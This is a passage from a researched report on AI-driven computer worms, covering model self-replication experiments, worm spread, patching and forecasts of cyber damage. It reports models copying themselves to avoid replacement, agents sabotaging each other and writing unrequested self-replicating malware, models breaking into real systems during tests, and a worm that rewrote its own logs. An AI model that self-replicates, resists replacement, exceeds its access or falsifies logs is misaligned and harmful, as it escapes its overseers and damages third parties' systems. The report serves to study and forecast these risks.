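The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own parameters, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. For Qwen, the column without refusals is more relevant, because an attacker who runs a model on their own hardware can usually get past its refusals. Most rates are based on fewer than 50 attempts, so small differences between models mean little.

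The improvement over time is too large to be chance. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues had tested five leading models on a set of tasks called RepliBench. They found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models could already do many of the separate steps. Stronger models have come out since Palisade's tests, so the best rates today are probably higher. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped self-replication from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards or hold up a release.

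Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Each server had a different flaw. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers had set up each machine to point to the next, so the model didn't have to search the internet for victims.

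An outbreak grows only if each copy of the malware produces more than one new copy on average. This average, the reproduction number, is p × m if a copy succeeds in a share p of its attempts and makes m attempts before somebody removes it, as long as there are plenty of suitable targets. At a success rate of 6%, a copy must last for 17 attempts to keep the number above 1, but at 81% it needs only two. Better models would therefore leave defenders much less time to remove each copy.

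Several experts doubted that Palisade's result means much outside the laboratory. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School puts the copied model file at about 119 gigabytes. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes. Sending that file takes 16 minutes even at one gigabit per second, and experts expected such transfers to stand out on a monitored network. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence thinks criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks are a more urgent problem.

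The objection about size is a good one for large models, but it weakens as small models improve. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, warned on behalf of Anthropic that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between cheap connected devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. A model of that size takes up roughly 5 to 18 gigabytes, depending on how precisely the file stores each parameter.

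Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in a row. GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests, though these may leave out whatever is hardest in practice. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think working replicators could follow soon after.

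Another kind of AI agent could spread without copying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that agents such as OpenClaw consist of a few small text files and use a model that runs elsewhere. To spread, they only have to copy the text files. But such an agent depends more on outside resources, and a company that supplies the model could presumably cut it off.

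### Speed

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines. Within ten minutes, Slammer reached over 90% of a population of machines more than 2,000 times as large. The Toronto worm is slower because it queries an AI model hundreds of times per target, while Slammer sent the same small program to every target.

Going from one machine to half of 33 takes four doublings, which average about 30 hours each. The table compares that average with the doubling times of the other worms. The last column shows how long unchecked exponential growth would take to get from one machine to 360,000, the number that Code Red infected.

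| Worm | Doubling time | Time to 360,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 6 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Code Red | 26 minutes | 8 hours |
| Palisade's chain, if one attempt in three succeeds | 2 hours | a day and a half |
| Toronto worm | 30 hours | 23 days |
| Small models on connected devices, if "days" means three | 3 days | 8 weeks |

The row for Palisade assumes that every copy keeps attacking, that failed attempts take as long as successful ones, and that there are 360,000 servers as easy to hack as those in the test, each with a powerful GPU. There are surely far fewer such servers. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator in which Palisade similarly assumes that agents spread as effectively in the real world as in its experiment.

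The row for the Toronto worm is also uncertain, because the worm's early growth was roughly linear, at about three machines a day, rather than exponential. At that pace, it would need some 300 years to infect 360,000 machines, compared with 23 days if it kept doubling. Which projection is closer depends on whether more copies attack more machines, and 33 machines are too few to tell, because copies soon have to compete for the remaining targets. The shared pool of GPUs adds to the uncertainty, since Guan and colleagues say it may have made the worm faster than one that started with a single GPU.

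Unlike Slammer, a slow worm gives people time to react. If the number of infected machines doubles every three days, defenders can stop an outbreak by cleaning the average machine within about four days. A company that monitors its network could manage that. But hardly anyone checks whether a TV box has malware, and nearly a million machines still had Conficker after six years. On devices that nobody maintains, a worm that takes days to double may still spread faster than people remove it.

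Guan and colleagues also expect the five days to shrink as models and chips improve, and nothing in their design would prevent that.

### Patching and AI for defenders

AI shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and its use in an attack. Three of the flaws in the Toronto experiment became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given published information about them, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). It didn't discover any new flaws. Guan and colleagues say it could take in newly published ones within hours, whereas Slammer's victims had months to install the patch that would have protected them.

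A worm that starts spreading earlier has many more targets. In the Exchange case of 2021, owners patched 80% of servers within ten days and over 92% within 23, so less than 8% would still have been vulnerable to a worm that arrived on day 23. If owners patched the same share of the remaining servers each day during the first ten days, about 85% would still have been vulnerable after one day.

The worm would then have to spread faster than owners patched their machines. Suppose it relied on that flaw alone, and the number of infected machines initially doubled every 30 hours. If owners patched as quickly as they patched Exchange, it would infect only about 30 machines for each one it started with before it ran out of targets. If they patched as slowly as users did from 2008 to 2014, when half took around 100 days to install a patch, patching would barely slow it down. So an AI-driven worm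 as slow as the Toronto one is dangerous mainly where owners patch slowly or where it can exploit many other flaws.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic set 45 AI agents to search 15 open-source software projects for flaws. The agents shared tips and tools on a forum, began to specialise, and found 266 flaws. Agents working independently found 21, 12 of which were among the 266. The two groups used different amounts of computing and searched different parts of the code, so the numbers don't show how much more efficient the forum made the agents. Another AI agent decided which reported flaws were real.

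Finding a flaw helps defenders only once someone writes a patch and owners install it. If AI finds flaws faster but owners patch at the same speed, more machines will have publicly known flaws at any given time, which an AI-driven worm can exploit. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend automating the testing of patches as well as the search for flaws. Defenders gain the most in software that updates itself, such as phones and web browsers, and the least in old industrial equipment and cheap devices whose makers no longer release updates.

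AI may help defenders much more against worms that depend on a rare, powerful exploit than against worms that spread through reused passwords. If a defender finds and fixes a flaw like the one behind EternalBlue before anyone else finds it, that prevents the outbreak.

### Shai-Hulud

Shai-Hulud, the best-known recent worm in actual use, also spread without exploiting a software flaw. It appeared in September 2025 in npm, the main public library from which programmers download ready-made JavaScript code. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm stole their login details and used them to publish infected versions of packages the programmer maintained. CISA counted more than 500 infected packages that month. A second version in November infected hundreds more and could delete a victim's files if it didn't find the logins it needed. Variants were still appearing in 2026.

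The Shai-Hulud worm followed a fixed procedure, so it was not AI-driven. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, concluded with moderate confidence that the worm's makers had used a language model to write some of its code. For now, the use of AI to help write ordinary malware is better documented than malware that plans its own attacks.

The worm also spread only through one library, whose operator could delete infected packages and cancel stolen logins. A worm on TV boxes would not have this weakness. Zhou and Freeman point out that a model spreading directly between devices has no central point that anyone could shut off.

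### Targeting and the maker's control

AI could make worms more selective. Guan and colleagues suggest that states could combine a worm like theirs with a way of choosing targets, to gain lasting access to particular machines on a large scale. A worm that can read the files on a machine could in principle identify it as a hospital's and leave it alone. That would weaken the trade-off in Maschmeyer's trilemma, because attackers would have to give up less control to reach many machines quickly.

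Selective targeting requires a model that rarely makes mistakes, and the Toronto model sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist. If a selective worm reached 100,000 machines, as Stuxnet did, and mistook 1% of them for targets, it would damage 1,000 machines it was meant to spare. Stuxnet checked for a particular configuration of industrial equipment, which left much less room for error. Selective targeting also only helps bystanders if the attackers want to spare them. NotPetya's makers could have identified the organisations they were about to hit, but they released the worm anyway.

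In another respect, AI makes a worm harder to control. The Toronto worm could rewrite its own code on a machine it had taken over, so the researchers couldn't trust its logs and checked every machine independently. A maker who programs limits into such a worm can't be sure that every later copy will keep them. In Palisade's chain, each copy passed on the original instructions in ordinary language, and the next copy had to interpret them. Morris's program did exactly what he had written, but he misjudged a single number in it. It's harder to predict what thousands of copies of a language model will do on machines their maker has never seen.

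### When nobody intends a worm

Humans deliberately started all of these worms. Palisade's models copied themselves because the researchers told them to, so the experiment shows what models can do but not whether they would do it unprompted. Air and colleagues mention two relevant studies. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a computing cluster. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their own files to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

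Agents have also written self-replicating code to get an ordinary task done. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents could add up to harmful results. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's experiments. Several agents had to rewrite the same program on a shared system, each in a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. When their work kept disappearing, they concluded that rivals were sabotaging them.

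*Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude agents began to shut down one another's programs and that some escalated to self-replicating malware, though nobody had asked for it. According to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. That is reassuring, but a worm that had already escaped would not necessarily stop spreading after a truce.

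Common Dreams, an American news site, reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had broken into two outside companies during tests and that three Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), OpenAI's model reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's models had a connection that was left open because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. The Anthropic cases resemble the Morris worm more than a rebellion, since the people in charge were wrong about what their program could reach.

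Groups of agents may be harder to stop than single ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board, which made the group more capable than any individual member. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

None of these models is known to have copied itself to the systems it broke into, so the incidents were not outbreaks. An accidental AI-driven worm would require an agent that has a reason to copy itself, is able to do so, and can reach vulnerable machines. Each of these conditions has now occurred separately. Anthropic ran its tests without the extra safeguards it adds to its public models, and those safeguards should make the same behaviour less likely in ordinary use. They do not protect against misbehaviour by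 freely downloadable models, which Palisade's results suggest were less than a year behind the best commercial models at copying themselves.

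## Forecasts of damage from AI-driven worms

The simplest way to forecast large cyber losses is to assume that they will happen as often as they have in the past. Johansmeyer's list contains ten events that cost more than $10 billion in 2025 dollars. Over the 28 years from 1998 to 2025, that is 0.36 a year. But nine of the ten happened between 2000 and 2008, and only NotPetya came later. Counting from 2009 gives one event in 17 years, or 0.06 a year, so the choice of starting date changes the forecast sixfold, even before any adjustment for AI.

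### Base rates without AI

The table assumes that events happen independently and at a constant rate within each period.

| Period | Events above $10 billion | Rate per year | 95% range for the rate | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2025 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.66 | 30% |
| 2009–2025 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.0015 to 0.33 | 6% |

If the loss figures are right, the later period is the better guide. If the rate had been constant since 1998, the chance of nine or more of the ten events falling in the first 11 years would be only about 1 in 700. But the later period contains only one event, so a rate based on it could easily be several times too high or too low.

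If the unreliable loss figures from before 2009 are ten times too high, none of the nine early events passed $10 billion, and the rate is one event in 28 years, or about 0.04 a year. NotPetya is also near the $10 billion threshold and would fall below it if it cost less than $7.7 billion at the time.

Halstead and Righetti forecast a narrower kind of event, data-damaging worms, which encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines. By their classification, only two of the ten events were data-damaging worms, NotPetya and the 2000 email worm ILOVEYOU. Two events in 28 years is a rate of 0.07 a year, almost the same as the rate since 2009. A 6% or 7% chance per year of a $10 billion loss is therefore a reasonable starting point for such worms. However, this estimate rests on only two events, and ILOVEYOU spread only when people opened an attachment.

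Halstead and Righetti count worms since 2009 that caused at least $1 billion in damage, including WannaCry and NotPetya. From these, they estimate a rate of about 13% a year and an expected loss on the order of $1 billion a year.

### The GovAI risk model

To estimate what AI would add, Halstead and Righetti assume that people write the worm and use AI to find flaws and write exploits for them. They exclude worms that can change their own code after release, as the Toronto worm could. Their forecast therefore doesn't cover AI-driven worms in the strict sense, which could pose additional risk. It also excludes deaths, physical damage and political consequences.

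The model sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into an operation. Hobbyists have a few days and up to $1,000, and lone professionals have several weeks and up to $10,000. Teams of about ten professionals, such as well-known criminal groups, have up to $1 million. States such as North Korea and Iran can use 100 people and $10 million, while the United States, China and Russia can use 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

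For each class, the model needs two probabilities for the coming year:

- **Capability** is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker in the class could build a data-damaging worm.
- **Willingness** is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release such a worm if able to.

Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of an attack from any of the five is then

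1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If only two classes posed a threat, with chances of 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected damage for the year. Halstead and Righetti calculate the expected damage if AI improves and if it doesn't, and the difference is the risk that AI adds.

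They count only the first major attack of the year, because that attack would change the odds of a second. Owners might rush to improve their security, or other attackers might copy the first. For the damage, they use their own range of $1 billion to $150 billion.

### Why elite exploits matter

Halstead and Righetti think the hardest part of building such a worm is the elite exploit. They define an elite exploit as one that needs no user action, lets the attacker run any code with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems.

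WannaCry and NotPetya both spread using the EternalBlue exploit. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the underlying flaw and writing the exploit, which cost roughly $180,000 to $910,000 if one to five analysts did the work. A program for encrypting or wiping files, comparable to those in the two worms, now sells for about $1,000.

The prices of elite exploits also suggest that few people can write them. Brokers who buy exploits for governments pay $1 million to $7 million for each one. If many of the world's 10,000 to 100,000 lone professional hackers could write one, prices would soon fall sharply.

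Halstead and Righetti also used an AI model, Opus 4.8, to analyse Google's database of previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited. They found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. The developers of these exploits were the United States and its allies, spyware companies and one prize-winning independent researcher. Halstead and Righetti call the analysis preliminary, and it would not include exploits that are still secret.

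The 2017 NSA leak only partly supports their view, because no one but states turned the leaked exploits into major worms. One developer combined seven of the leaked tools in a worm called EternalRocks, but gave it no destructive function and shut it down within weeks, after press coverage. Building the rest of a worm evidently takes skill too. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry took 3 to 25 person-months to build, depending on the assumptions used.

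An elite exploit may not be necessary, either. NotPetya also spread with stolen login details, and the Toronto worm could exploit weak passwords. Halstead and Righetti accept that a worm could combine many weaker exploits, rely on some user action, or adapt after release, and that AI might make some of these methods possible sooner. A company that tested its models only for elite exploits could miss these other methods.

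### The survey

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Respondents received a 16-page summary of the research that left out the researchers' own estimates.

In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts took part. In a second round, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts replied.

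Respondents gave estimates with and without a specific advance in AI. They had to imagine a study at the end of 2025 showing that a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could write elite exploits with the best AI models and three months of full-time work. By default, they were to assume that the models had no safeguards and anyone could download them.

The table shows the estimates without this advance. Each cell gives the median for the researchers, the experts and the superforecasters, in that order.

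| Attacker | Willing to release a worm | Able to write an elite exploit | Able to do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| Lone professional | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Team of ten | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| State such as North Korea | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| Leading state | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

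The widest disagreement is about the willingness of criminal teams, which Halstead and Righetti put at only 4% and the superforecasters at 90%. Halstead and Righetti's estimate is low because such groups had the ability between 1998 and 2008 but never released a worm that they could expect to devastate a country. A worm that spreads too far attracts the police, which is apparently why Conficker's makers never used their network of infected machines for a significant attack. The superforecasters' estimate may reflect the number of groups, since there are between 100 and 1,000 and only one has to be willing.

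Some of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile with past attacks. They give a state like North Korea only a 55% chance of being able to build the rest of a worm, although North Korea released WannaCry a month after the leak. These figures are also medians of just four people's answers, and individual answers varied widely. Some experts gave such states a 1% to 5% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, while several others put the chance above 50%.

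### How much risk AI adds

A rough version of the calculation shows where the added risk comes from. If a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could write elite exploits with AI, a team of ten would have a 94% chance of including at least one who could. The calculation therefore assumes that every team and state gains this ability, along with a quarter of lone professionals, and that nothing else in the table changes.

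| Chance of a major worm attack in a year | Researchers | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without better AI | 4% | 38% | 26% |
| With it | 10% | 56% | 57% |

These figures come from multiplying medians, so a full simulation would give somewhat different ones. For the superforecasters, most of the increase comes from criminal teams, whose chance of attacking rises from 11% to 45%. The chance for lone professionals, the subject of the survey's condition, rises only from almost zero to just under 2%. The experts' figure for lone professionals stays at zero, because the experts think a lone professional couldn't build the rest of the worm. That could be too optimistic, since an AI that writes elite exploits would probably also be good at the other programming.

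The experts' starting point of 38% is about three times the historical rate of 13%, mainly because they see a 35% chance each year that a leading state would be willing to release such a worm. Leading states have probably been able to release one throughout the period since 2009, but only Russia has done so, once.

In their full simulation, Halstead and Righetti find that the advance would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. Within each group of forecasters, the top of the 90% range for expected damage is 10 to 100 times the bottom.

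Respondents also estimated the risk directly, without the model. The median chance of at least one data-damaging worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled if AI met the condition. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

The direct estimates are higher partly because they include every attack in the year, but respondents also seem to have started from a high baseline. If "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion, a fivefold increase implies a baseline of at least $4 billion a year without the advance. By Halstead and Righetti's estimates, WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, an average of less than $0.7 billion a year since 2009. That past rate doesn't justify the respondents' baseline, though they may have had good reasons to expect worse.

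### Safeguards, defenders and timing

Halstead and Righetti asked about two policies for reducing the risk. Under the first, a company would keep its model private and add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Under the second, it would give trusted defenders four months with an unrestricted version before letting anyone download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each policy would lower the risk compared with immediate, unrestricted release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

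Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, because skilled ones could get around them. That would make safeguards less useful if most of the added risk comes from criminal teams, as the superforecasters' answers imply. Several respondents doubted that four months would give defenders enough time, and some argued that the eventual release would undo much of the benefit.

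The risk model does not account for defenders' use of AI. Halstead and Righetti think the danger would probably be greatest in the first two weeks to three months after a release, while owners are still installing patches. Defenders might begin to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as versions that developers had checked with AI replaced older software. A full-year forecast could therefore overstate the danger in later months even if it is right about the first few.

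The median superforecaster expected AI to meet the survey's condition in 2029, and the median expert in 2031. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos. When the survey began, the best models were good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits, and in 2026 they became much better at writing them. Halstead and Righetti now say the forecast dates look too late.

They don't think AI has met the condition yet, because when they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards against hacking. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet it. In Palisade's tests of self-copying, downloadable models were less than a year behind the best commercial ones. If the gap is similar for writing exploits, such a model could arrive in 2027.

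### Weaknesses of the forecast

There were too few respondents for small differences between groups to mean much. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents had no chance to discuss and revise their answers. No one can score the forecasts that depend on AI meeting the condition by the end of 2025, because AI didn't meet it by then.

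A more basic problem is that the model has no separate term for the number of attackers. A willingness of 99% could mean that five lone professionals would release a worm if they could, or that 500 would. Suppose AI lets a quarter of them write elite exploits, and 7% can do the rest, as the superforecasters estimate. If these abilities are independent, 1.75% could build the whole worm. The chance that at least one could build it is then about 8% with five willing professionals and nearly 100% with 500, but the model gives just under 2% in both cases. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term might have been better.

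Medians also hide the largest forecast losses. If eleven superforecasters expected $10 billion of damage a year and two expected $1 trillion, the median would be $10 billion but the average would be over $160 billion. The median protects the result from one careless answer, but it also discards the opinion of anyone with a good reason to expect a catastrophe.

The same problem affects the simulated results. If a forecast follows a lognormal distribution and its 90% range spans a factor of 100, its mean is about 2.7 times its median. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would usually want the mean.

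The survey had no question about the likelihood of losses far above $10 billion. Two people who agree on the chance of a $10 billion worm could still disagree widely about the chance of a $1 trillion one. If losses above $10 billion follow a power law, one in ten of them exceeds $1 trillion with a tail index of 0.5, but only about one in 350 does with an index of 1.27. Both indices are consistent with some part of Johansmeyer's list, so past losses don't show which index is right.

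Halstead and Righetti's risk model caps damage at $150 billion. That is reasonable for a best estimate, but it means the model can't settle whether AI-driven worms could do more damage. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, covers capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage, and the survey doesn't show how much of the added risk lies above that level.

### SaferAI's model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, including phishing, ransomware, espionage and disruption of infrastructure. None is specifically a worm attack. The model, developed mainly at the research organisation SaferAI, estimates the yearly damage from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

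They link these factors to two tests of hacking ability. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or patch. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. A company could then use a new model's test scores to estimate the added risk, whereas the GovAI survey covers only one hypothetical test result.

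Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, and revised them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

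With the best AI of 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further when attackers had an AI that could solve every task in both tests. No single factor explained the increases. Murray and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact values. Their model, like the GovAI model, does not include how defenders would respond.

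In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent reduction came from how they expressed uncertainty. They gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

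This model would be hard to apply to a worm. It multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, which works well for thousands of separate ransomware attacks because the yearly total is usually close to the average. With worms, one success can cause nearly all the damage in a decade, so the average is a poor estimate of the damage in any particular year.

Murray and colleagues recognise that rare, catastrophic attacks may contribute much of the expected harm and that experts find them hard to estimate by intuition. They suggest modelling the tail separately and giving decision-makers the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Respondents to the GovAI survey have already estimated this probability for $10 billion. Asking the same question about $100 billion and $1 trillion would show how heavy a tail they expect.
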